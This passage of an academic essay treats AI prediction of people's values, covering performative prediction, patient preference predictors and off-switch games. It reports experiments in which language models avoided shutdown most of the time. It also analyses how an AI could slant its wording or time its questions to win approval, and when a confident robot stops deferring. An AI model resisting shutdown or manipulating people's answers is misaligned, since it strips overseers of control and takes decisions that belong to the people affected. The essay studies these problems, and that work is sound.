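A more capable AI would still settle many cases that confuse interviewers. It could work out how the man who always takes the quieter flat ranks his options, even though he cannot say, and it could discount the tea drinker's slips. It could also notice that the teacher rejects A under one wording only because she takes "daily help" to mean a nursing home. Because she reached her answer through that misunderstanding, there is reason to set it aside. The limit applies to the conflicts that remain after the AI has allowed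 for every slip and misunderstanding.

One way to resolve conflicting answers is to count how often someone gives each one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses an option in 75 per cent of contexts, developers can reasonably train a model on that as a weak preference. But the percentage depends on which contexts they count. Suppose the teacher picks B whenever independence comes first and A whenever length of life does. If three of four wordings put independence first, she picks B 75 per cent of the time. If the analyst adds four wordings that put length of life first, she picks B only 37.5 per cent of the time, though nothing about her has changed. Ghafouri and colleagues make an exception for variation that follows surface wording or the order of presentation, which they think a model should not learn. This rule is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about which influences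 are legitimate, and developers cannot derive that judgment from her answers alone.

### What reflection would have to settle

One could reply that the answer that counts is the one the teacher would reach after careful thought. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, take a similar view of software that predicts what incapacitated patients would want. A critic, Schwan, had asked whether such software should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues favour the second. They give the example of a patient who would refuse intravenous medicine because of a morbid fear of needles. They do not think this fear is a good enough reason for doctors to withhold the medicine.

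The needle case is fairly easy because the fear conflicts with most of what the patient wants, so he would probably disown it. The teacher would disown neither her wish for independence nor her wish for a longer life. The reply depends on reflection still leading her to one conclusion. A capable AI could check this by predicting where her reflection would end from a hundred starting points, each with different facts, memories and conversations. If 95 led to B, the AI would have good reason to expect her to settle on B. If half led to each option, it would have learned that reflection does not decide the matter.

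The reply also assumes that only some courses of reflection count. The AI could predict which ones the teacher would accept as her own way of thinking things through. But that is another question about her values, and her answer may also depend on how someone asks. If she would give the same answer however someone asked, there is no further problem, but nothing guarantees that she would.

Even if every course of reflection would lead the teacher to B, she has not yet gone through any of them, so the AI would be predicting a value she does not yet hold. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people should reflectively endorse the values they develop through contact with AI. A forecast that the teacher would endorse B is evidence about where her thinking would lead, but it is not an endorsement. If she were unconscious and doctors had to act, such a forecast might still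 be the best guide available.

### When the prediction reaches the person

A prediction is silent if nothing the person sees before answering depends on it. Many predictions instead reach people as a rating on a screen, an option already ticked, the order of a list or a draft to approve, and people may not realise that a prediction was involved. Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* describes how this happens in recommendation systems. A system that predicts a person will like something shows them more of it, and people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so the prediction comes true partly because the system acted on it.

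Some simple arithmetic shows what this does to measurements of accuracy. Suppose a system shows someone a predicted rating p and then asks for her own. Let m be the rating she would have given unprompted, and let b, between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to the prediction. Her rating r is

r = (1 − b)m + bp

The system's measured error is the gap between her rating and the prediction:

|r − p| = (1 − b)|m − p|

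If she would have rated independent living at 60 out of 100 and the system shows her 65, the true error is 5 points. The measured error depends on b:

| Weight on the prediction (b) | Her rating | Measured error | How far the prediction moved her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 62 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 65 | 0 | 5 |

With b at 0.8, a prediction that is 5 points off looks 1 point off. With b at 1, every prediction comes true, including a random one. A developer who compared systems by their apparent errors could choose the more influential system over the more accurate one. For example, a system with true errors of 5 points and a b of 0.8 would appear to beat a system that has errors of 2 points but doesn't show people its predictions. Accuracy among people who saw the prediction is therefore no evidence that the system discovered anything about them.

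To measure the true error, the developer needs a held-out group. The system predicts ratings for a random sample of users and stores the predictions without using them in anything those users see. It then asks the users for their ratings in the ordinary way and compares these with the stored predictions. The users have to be in the held-out group from the start, because following the system's recommendations for a year may already have changed what someone would say unprompted.

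The developer can also estimate b by adding a random amount to some of the displayed predictions. If adding 10 points raises people's ratings by 8 on average, b is 0.8. If b is the same for everyone, the developer can then work backwards to each person's unprompted rating:

m = (r − bp) / (1 − b)

In the example, this gives (64 − 52) / 0.2 = 60. But the calculation becomes less reliable as b approaches 1. When b is 0.8, a 1-point error in the person's rating becomes a 5-point error in m, and when b is 1, the formula divides by zero. Also, showing people false predictions may be acceptable for films but not for decisions about their care.

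A held-out group removes the influence of the prediction but not of the question. The teacher may still have worked out her unprompted 60 on the spot. The developer also has to vary the wording within the held-out group to find out whether the system has predicted the teacher's settled value or only her response to one questionnaire.

### Ratings, suggestions and drafts

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on the effect of displayed predictions. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and the rating that a recommender system had shown them influenced their own. Inexperience with the programme therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The effect was linear over a range of changes to the displayed rating, as the formula assumes.

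The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was. If this holds for AI in general, b will be highest for the systems that people trust most, and those systems' accuracy on displayed predictions will be the least informative. In later experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that graphical displays reduced the bias more than numerical ones, but no display removed it. The bias came partly from scale compatibility, which also leads people to give a dollar prize more weight when they answer in dollars.

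Some experiments record people's answers before showing them the AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched 32.7 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed. At those rates, an AI that guessed at random would initially agree with people half the time, but would agree with their final answers about 66 per cent of the time. People can reasonably defer to an AI that they think judges faces better than they do, but they have less reason to defer to it about what they value.

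Writing assistants can influence people's opinions without showing them anything labelled as a prediction. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant was biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

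Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger test in March 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, participants' stated attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions had a stronger effect than pre-written arguments. The arguments in the suggestions are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. The researchers measured attitudes in a survey after the writing task, so the experiments do not show how long the change lasted.

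*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an opinionated assistant can shift people's views. Its participants adopted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they considered. This is a particular risk for unformed values. The teacher sincerely agrees that both independence and a long life matter, so an assistant that suggests only one of these could lead her to a conclusion without saying anything false or unwelcome. The researchers note that their study is not strictly causal and that a neutral assistant might not have the same effect.

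An AI can also write the whole answer. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. An AI model then wrote its own version of the paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, and most edits were minor. They may have left the other 77 per cent alone because the drafts were right, because they were close enough or because editing is a chore, so a developer who counted every unedited draft as a correct prediction could overstate the model's accuracy. These participants had also stated their own opinions first, whereas someone who has not formed an opinion has less to check a draft against.

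### Why a stable prediction need not be a good one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because it predicts she may default, which makes her more likely to default. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ for its loss, a measure of how wrong it is. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of success:

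- **Performatively stable:** the settings θ* minimise the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when the data Z come from D(θ*).
- **Performatively optimal:** the settings θ minimise the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ).

A model is stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data it has helped to create. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data that it would itself help to create. Developers often respond to errors by retraining a model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data do not change too much when the model changes.

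In the teacher's case, retraining may correct the original error or make it permanent. Suppose b is 0.8 and the system uses each of her ratings as its next prediction. If she would still say 60 unprompted, the system's true error shrinks from 5 points to 4, then to 3.2, and eventually disappears. But if she adopts the 64 she gave as her own view, her unprompted rating and the system's next prediction are both 64, and further retraining changes neither. If the first prediction had been 90, both would have settled at 84. The system would look perfectly accurate in either case, even to a developer who later stopped showing her its predictions.

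A stable point can also have a higher prediction error than another forecast. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose heads has a 60 per cent chance when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. The stable forecast is 62.5 per cent, which matches the resulting chance of heads. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 66.7 per cent, even though heads then comes up only 63.3 per cent of the time. The exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes the outcome less uncertain. A system that developers reward only for accuracy can therefore score better by pushing people further in the direction they already lean.

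Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that a stable model can be the worst one available. In a version of their example, the outcome is 0.75θ, and each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches zero. But the model's loss on the outcomes it produces is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so each round makes the model worse. They chose this loss function to prove that such cases exist, and the example does not show how common they are.

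The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it false. But *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that algorithms can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, including within many chosen groups, regardless of how the predictions influence those outcomes. These predictions may still explain none of the variation between people. Suppose people choose at random when told that they are equally likely to pick either option, but always follow a confident prediction. A system that tells everyone "50 per cent" will be right on average, but it won't help us predict what any one person will choose. Predictions can be accurate in this sense whether or not people had values to discover, so this accuracy is not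 evidence that they did.

### Predicting for patients who cannot answer

Doctors sometimes have to choose a treatment for a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia and left no instructions. They usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how researchers test these judgments. They ask patients what they would want in hypothetical scenarios, then ask relatives to predict the answers. A review of 16 such studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. According to Bioethics Today's *Nobody Knows What You'll Want*, relatives were wrong about a third of the time, and discussing treatment with the patient beforehand did not make them more accurate.

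In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. It would use large surveys to relate treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, religion and occupation, then estimate what a particular patient would want (*From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). Georg Starke and colleagues built an early version with machine learning, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). The predictor was right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, and TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* reports that it predicted people's wishes about cardiac arrest at least as well as relatives did.

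Earp and colleagues want to go further by training a language model on the patient's own writing, health records and interviews. They cite a study in which AI agents built from interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their survey answers about 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their own answers, for example, the agents would match about 68 per cent of them, not 85 per cent. Earp and colleagues treat 85 per cent accuracy as possible for a medical version, but acknowledge that only a working prototype can show its actual accuracy.

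They also accept that nobody can fully validate such a system. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment cannot confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may have changed because of the illness. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions. This is a reasonable way to compare software with relatives, but a predictor can match those answers and still be wrong about the patient's values, since people may construct their answers during the survey. Matching survey answers also only partly measures success at the goal that Earp and colleagues set, which is to predict the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values.

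*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the personalised version fails whether or not the patient's emails and records contain evidence of what she wanted. If they do, relatives and doctors should read that evidence directly, with its date and context. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people, and its answer only appears personal. Marchegiani proposes software that retrieves the patient's own statements without generating an answer. This would show how much evidence there is, but relatives would still have to weigh conflicting statements. For someone like the teacher, retrieval might find years of remarks about independence and grandchildren but none that compares the two. A predictor would still produce an answer, but how it weighed independence against grandchildren would depend on its training.

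Sharadin objects that a predictor trained for accuracy may become more accurate by shaping the preferences it predicts. He argues that developers should show they have ruled this out before testing such systems on patients. The danger is greatest while patients can still read and respond to a prediction, before they lose consciousness. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that the software could draft advance directives, which record people's treatment wishes, for people to approve or edit while they are still well. This would let people correct mistakes, but it would also show them a prediction that could influence their answers. If most people sign without changes, as most participants left the AI's political paragraphs unedited, the signed document will seem to confirm the prediction. Asking people for their own answers first would at least leave a record to compare with the draft.

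A prediction can also influence relatives. Earp and colleagues discuss the concern that families under strain may find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer. They reply that families could choose whether to use the software and that people should remain responsible for the decision. Many relatives seem to want this arrangement. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that relatives should decide how doctors use it.

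Developers could have the software predict the patient's answer under several wordings of the question and report all the results, so that it does not present an unformed value as a settled one. If it predicted that she would refuse a ventilator under every wording, and held-out tests had shown it to be accurate, relatives would have some reason to rely on the prediction. If the predicted answer changed with the wording, a single figure such as "62 per cent likely to refuse" would hide that variation, which is the most useful result.

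## Deciding whether the AI should ask, act or wait

An AI that can predict what the retired teacher would say still has to decide whether to act on its prediction, do nothing for now, or put a proposal to her and accept her answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this decision to find out when a robot would let a person switch it off instead of disabling the switch.

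### Why an uncertain robot defers

In the game, the robot tries to maximise a person's utility but does not know how much utility, U, she would get from an action it is considering. It has three moves:

- **Act:** she gets U.
- **Do nothing:** she gets 0.
- **Defer:** the robot proposes the action and waits. She gets U if she approves and 0 if she switches the robot off.

A rational person approves when U is zero or more and refuses when it is negative. By deferring, the robot keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones.

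Russell gives an example in *Human Compatible*, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through its numbers. An AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob treats every utility between −40 and 60 as equally likely. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel, and in those cases it is worth 30 to her on average:

Act: (−40 + 60) / 2 = 10

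Defer: (0.6 × 30) + (0.4 × 0) = 18

The extra 8 comes from the bookings Alice would have disliked, which have a 40 per cent chance and an average loss of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this works for any belief the robot might have. Let Δ be the value of deferring minus the value of the robot's best alternative. If the person is rational, then

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]} ≥ 0

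Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or doing nothing, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the hotel example, Δ is 8, the smaller of 18 and 8. The incentive to defer shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain.

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain about the person's preferences and she is good at choosing in line with them. She must therefore have a utility, U, that her approval can reveal. She need not be able to put it into words, so the game covers the man who always takes the quieter flat. But the game fixes U before the robot proposes anything, so it leaves out a teacher who has no view until someone asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that if the person's decision is a random event unrelated to U, deferring to her is never better than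 the best of the robot's other moves.

### How many mistakes deference can survive

Between a perfectly rational person and a lightning strike are people who make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that

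Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person approves an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of deferring to someone whose approval responds to her utility. If her approval does not respond to her utility, only the second term is left, and that term is never positive.

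Neth shows how few mistakes it can take to remove the incentive. Suppose Rob is more confident and treats every utility between −10 and 90 as equally likely. Acting is now worth 40 and deferring 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, a gain of only half a point. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once the error rate ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, and Rob then books the hotel without asking. With the original beliefs, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and Rob would keep deferring until the error rate reached about 31 per cent. In the experiments on kidney patients and gambles, people changed their answers to repeated questions far more often than 1.2 per cent of the time. Not all of these changes were mistakes, but a confident robot that treated them as mistakes would stop deferring.

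One could reply that Rob is right to act if Alice's answers are unreliable and Rob's beliefs are reasonable. Neth responds that the game was meant to make deference safe without requiring designers to specify people's preferences correctly, and that specifying the right prior beliefs is presumably just as hard. He applies this to Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that was confident in the plan and slightly doubtful about people's answers would carry it out without asking.

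Neth also distinguishes deferring from asking. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, asking would never lower its expected utility. But at an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. So an AI that often asks for people's views does not necessarily defer to them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. According to Neth, the theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real AI systems will meet these conditions, partly because exact updating can take too much computation. The theorem also requires that learning leave the agent's options and utilities unchanged. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, but sets this complication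 aside. A question that creates a value breaks the assumption of unchanged utilities, so the theorem no longer guarantees that asking is worthwhile.

### One proposal and three kinds of approval

Suppose an AI that runs the teacher's household could arrange for a carer to come every morning for a year. The AI thinks this is equally likely to be worth +30 or −20 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking therefore has an expected value of 5. The value of asking depends on how her approval is related to the value of the carer.

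**Approval tracks the value.** She can tell whether she would welcome the carer and approves only if she would. Asking is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15.

**Approval is unrelated to the value.** She says yes with probability q, whether or not the carer would suit her. Asking is worth q × 5, which is never more than acting is worth.

**Approval creates the value.** She has no view beforehand, but saying yes makes her welcome the help, so the carer is worth +30 whenever she approves. Asking is worth 30q if the AI scores outcomes by the preference she holds afterwards. This calculation doesn't settle whether the AI should score them that way.

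The AI can influence q through its wording. Suppose a neutral question gets a yes half the time, and a slanted one always does:

| Her approval | Act without asking | Ask neutrally | Ask in a slanted way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the value | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Is unrelated to the value | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Creates the value | 5 | 15 | 30 |

Slanting the question destroys the benefit of asking if her approval reflects a value she already holds, because she no longer refuses a carer she would dislike. If her approval creates the value, slanting the question doubles the benefit, so the AI gains by asking in whatever way is most likely to get a yes. It can do this without saying anything false. Even if developers fixed the wording, the AI could still choose when to ask, such as just after she has had a fall.

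The AI cannot tell which row it is in from her answers to the neutral question, because she says yes half the time in all three. But in this example, even a modest chance that she has a formed value is a good enough reason to ask. If the AI gives probability w to her approval tracking the value and 1 − w to its being unrelated, a neutral question is worth 15w + 2.5(1 − w), which exceeds 5 once w is above 20 per cent.

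*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula for the value of deferring, whatever the robot believes about U and whatever pattern of mistakes the person makes. The formula multiplies the chance that U is positive by the chance that the person then approves and by the average gain, does the same for negative U, and adds the two results. It gives the figures in the first two rows but cannot give the 30q in the last row, because in the paper's game "Nature" chooses the person's utility before the robot moves, so the robot's actions cannot change it.

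### When the options do not compare

The teacher might also be unable to rank the proposal against her present arrangement. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes this possibility. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends the other a message. Here the message is a record of the person's choices, which the robot uses to estimate her utility before it acts, does nothing or defers.

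They confirmed that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes, and that it has no reason to defer to an error-prone person if it is certain of her utility. In their simulations, robots that learned from 30 noisy choices but kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred. If asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. Developers who want an AI to consult people should therefore avoid penalising it for asking. In the hotel example, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty to Alice is less than 8, and in Neth's version only if it is less than 0.5.

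Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close. If the robot defers to her, she does not pick one, so deferring has a set of payoffs instead of a single number. The set contains the utility of the proposal and the utility of the present arrangement, each minus a small penalty for imprecision. To compare this set with the value of acting, the robot needs a rule, and they examine two:

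- **Worst-case rule:** defer if the lowest payoff in the set is at least as high as the best alternative.
- **Best-case rule:** defer if the highest payoff in the set is at least as high as the best alternative.

The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a change to the teacher's medication has a 90 per cent chance of a benefit of 4, too small for her to distinguish from no change, and a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 20, which she would recognise and refuse. Acting is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6. Before subtracting the penalty, deferring is worth 3.6 if she ends up on the new medication when she is undecided, and 0 if she stays on the old one. A robot using the best-case rule defers, since 3.6 is more than 1.6. A robot using the worst-case rule values deferring at 0, so it changes her medication without asking.

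The more pessimistic rule thus removes her chance to refuse a serious harm. Her utility doesn't determine which rule is right, so the designers have to choose one.

This person still has a single utility function but fails to notice small differences. The graduate who cannot rank law and music is closer to another version of the model, in which a person has several utility functions, as in Aumann's account of incomplete preferences. One option ranks above another only when all of them rank it higher. Benavoli and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better. But acting may not be dominated either, which leaves the robot undecided. They expect robots to defer more often in such cases, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

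The follow-up paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows what happens when a robot forces such a person to choose. She might choose by weighting her utilities, but the weights may vary from one occasion to the next, so she sometimes reverses her choice. She looks to the robot like someone with one utility who makes mistakes, especially when the trade-off is sharp. A robot that is certain of her utility then has no reason to defer to her, although she has done nothing irrational.

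Letting the person say that the options are incomparable restores the earlier result. People use a "don't know" option when experimenters offer one, but developers who train language models on human preferences usually make raters pick one of two replies. This fix works for incomplete preferences but not for a value that the question creates, because the person's utilities, however many she has, are still fixed before she sends her message.

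### A person who is still learning what she likes

Waiting can be better than asking or acting if the person will know more later. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning her own preferences. A multi-armed bandit is like a row of slot machines whose average payouts the player does not know. In each round, the person says which machine she wants, and the robot plays either that one or another. She sees the reward, but the robot sees only her requests.

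The robot can help even though it never sees a reward. Chan and colleagues proved that if the person most often requests the arm that has given the best rewards so far, a robot can ensure that the pair eventually settle on the best arm. The robot does this by having her try every arm from time to time and otherwise pulling the one she has requested most.

A robot can do harm if it assumes that a person already knows what she wants. Suppose a good option gives poor rewards the first few times. She stops requesting it, the robot concludes that she dislikes it, and neither of them tries it again. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this assumption left the person worse off than she would have been without a robot under four of the five learning strategies tested.

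In another version, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets her choose. The trained robots first gave her experience of the different arms, then observed what she chose, and finally used what they had learned to pull the arm that seemed best. They gave her this experience only when they had been designed to help someone who was learning. For the teacher, this would mean offering different kinds of help for a few weeks before asking which she prefers.

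The simulations also showed that the people who learn best alone are not always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to stay with an arm after a reward and switch after a failure. Simulated people who used it did poorly alone, but the robot could infer from their choices exactly what happened in each round. With its help, they did almost as well as people using the best strategy unassisted. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may learn differently.

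Their model still assumes that the person's preferences already exist, because the game fixes each arm's average payout before the first pull. Trying an arm reveals its payout without changing it. But when someone is still forming a preference, trying an option may change how much she likes it. Suppose the teacher would value a morning carer and a daily lunch club equally, at 10 each, and every month of either adds 5 to its value as she gets used to it. After three months with the carer, she values the carer at 25 and the club at 10. She asks to keep the carer, and the robot's records are the same as if it had discovered a preference she already had. If she had spent those three months at the club, she would have asked to keep the club instead.

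Developers could check for this by randomly choosing which option people try first, then seeing whether the starting option still matters once people have tried both for long enough.

### Reasons to defer when there is no answer to find

If the teacher has no settled value, the AI cannot justify deferring to her on the grounds that she knows something it doesn't. But it has other reasons to let her decide, or to wait.

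One is that some actions are hard to reverse. Suppose the teacher can cancel the carer after a month, and a disappointing month is worth −2 to her. Starting the arrangement is now worth (0.5 × 30) − (0.5 × 2) = 14, compared with 5 when it lasted a year. This is nearly as much as asking her would be worth if she already knew what she wanted. She only has to find out during the month whether she likes having a carer. A trial is therefore often better than a question when her answer would be unrelated to how things turn out. It is a less reliable guide to what she wants if she keeps the carer because cancelling is awkward, or because she has grown used to the help.

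No such trial is possible for a risky operation. Neth's examples of irreversible actions include using up a non-renewable resource and permanently changing people's preferences. The second is easy to miss, because an action that someone can cancel at any time may still change her preferences so that she no longer wants to cancel it. Waiting may also be irreversible. If the teacher's condition gets worse while the AI waits for her to form a view, she may lose the chance to have the operation.

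A related reason is to keep her options open. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says a robot in an assistance game generally avoids changing things when it doesn't know how much people value them. Even a robot that knows nothing about people's preferences will take "empowering" actions, which increase what people can do. For example, an exercise programme that keeps the teacher strong would help her whether she later puts independence or length of life first.

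But an AI cannot preserve every option, and counting them doesn't show which ones matter. A choice of ten brands of walking frame is worth less to her than the option of staying in her home. Her basic values can guide the AI, even though they don't settle the trade-off. She cares about both independence and a long life, so the AI can prioritize options that serve either.

A third reason is that the teacher has a right to decide about her own life. Unlike the first two, this reason depends on who makes the final decision. Russell writes that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. If so, the AI should not choose for her merely because she has yet to form a preference, just as a doctor may not operate merely because a patient is undecided. The right to decide for oneself has limits, since a toddler has no right to drive a car, but the teacher has it even if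 she has no answer ready and is no better than the AI at predicting what will suit her.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains how an agent could defer for a reason like this. On a walk, his dog picks up something it wants to eat, but drops it when told to, because it prefers to let go once its owner has asked. In the same way, an AI might prefer to go ahead with a plan but prefer to stop if someone objects, because it cares about respecting people's preferences. The objection gives the AI a reason to stop even if the AI learns nothing new from it about whether the plan is good.

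Researchers have proposed several ways to build such deference:

- Benavoli and colleagues give instructions to shut down strict priority over every other task. A fixed bonus for obeying would not be enough, because a large enough number of tasks could outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make the tasks impossible to compare with one another. Their robot therefore puts obeying first and compares tasks only among the options that obey.
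- *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts shutdown. The off-switch result, by contrast, applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise a person's utility.
- In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI learns when to ask and when to act alone. Its incentive to ask comes from the rewards in training and not from uncertainty about a person's values.

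Some evidence suggests that direct instructions can make AI systems defer. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen language models that continuing to the next task would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a later study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply. These studies used artificial tasks and older models, and they show only that clear instructions can work.

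Obeying a shutdown instruction is also simpler than respecting someone's decisions. Benavoli and colleagues note that "shut down" has a fairly clear meaning, whereas giving strict priority to a vaguer rule can have absurd results. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey carries a small risk of killing someone. "Let her decide" is similarly vague. The teacher would not want the AI to consult her about every light switch, so someone has to specify which decisions are hers to make.

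Her right to decide also makes a refusal different from an approval. If she refuses the carer, the AI should not arrange one, even if she formed her objection on the spot. But if she approves because the AI picked the wording most likely to get a yes, it is much less clear that she has exercised her right, since the AI has largely made the decision.

### What changes as the AI becomes more capable

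As an AI gets better at predicting what a person wants, it has less reason to defer to them for information. If Rob could learn exactly how much Alice would like each hotel, it would book only those she wanted. This would be worth 18 on average, the same as deferring, so if asking caused even a slight inconvenience, Rob would do better not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what the person wants from those sources, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that this kind of deference depends both on how accurately the AI judges its own uncertainty and on where it can get its information.

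If the teacher's answer depends on how the AI asks, the AI will be left with several conflicting answers even if it predicts her perfectly. Asking her would produce one of them, but the AI would in effect choose which one by how it asked.

An AI still has reason to favor reversible actions as long as a person's preference could develop in different ways. That reason may become stronger as the AI becomes more capable, because it can then make larger changes that nobody can undo. The AI also still has reason to keep open the options the person might come to want. But if it can predict that she would never use an option, however her preferences developed, it has little reason to preserve that option for her sake.

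The teacher's right to decide does not depend on the AI's ignorance, so better prediction doesn't weaken it. But a more capable AI will also be better at getting people to agree. If it can get almost anyone to say yes, requiring it to ask first will protect her very little unless there are also limits on how it may ask.

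## Choosing among the values a person could come to hold

Suppose the AI that runs the retired teacher's household will talk with her most days for a year, after which she has to choose between ten years with daily help (A) and eight independent years (B). If the AI often brings up her grandchildren, she will come to put length of life first. If it often brings up her father's last years, she will come to put independence first. Either way she will hold the value firmly, give good reasons for it and be grateful for the conversations. She will then rate the options out of 100 like this:

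| Value she comes to hold | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life first | 90 | 40 |
| Independence first | 30 | 70 |

Suppose a person could come to hold either of two values, depending on what an AI talks about with her. She holds neither yet, so neither describes what she wants more accurately than the other. The AI needs another standard for deciding what to talk about, and its designers need to know whether it could meet that standard simply by changing her. If she would approve of either result, her approval isn't evidence that the AI chose well.

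The simplest standard is how satisfied she ends up. It favours talking about the grandchildren, because she would then rate A at 90, whereas the other conversations would lead her to rate B at 70. But the higher rating only means that she would be easier to please after that conversation, and the AI could raise her rating further by teaching her to be content with anything.

### Preferences that the AI can change

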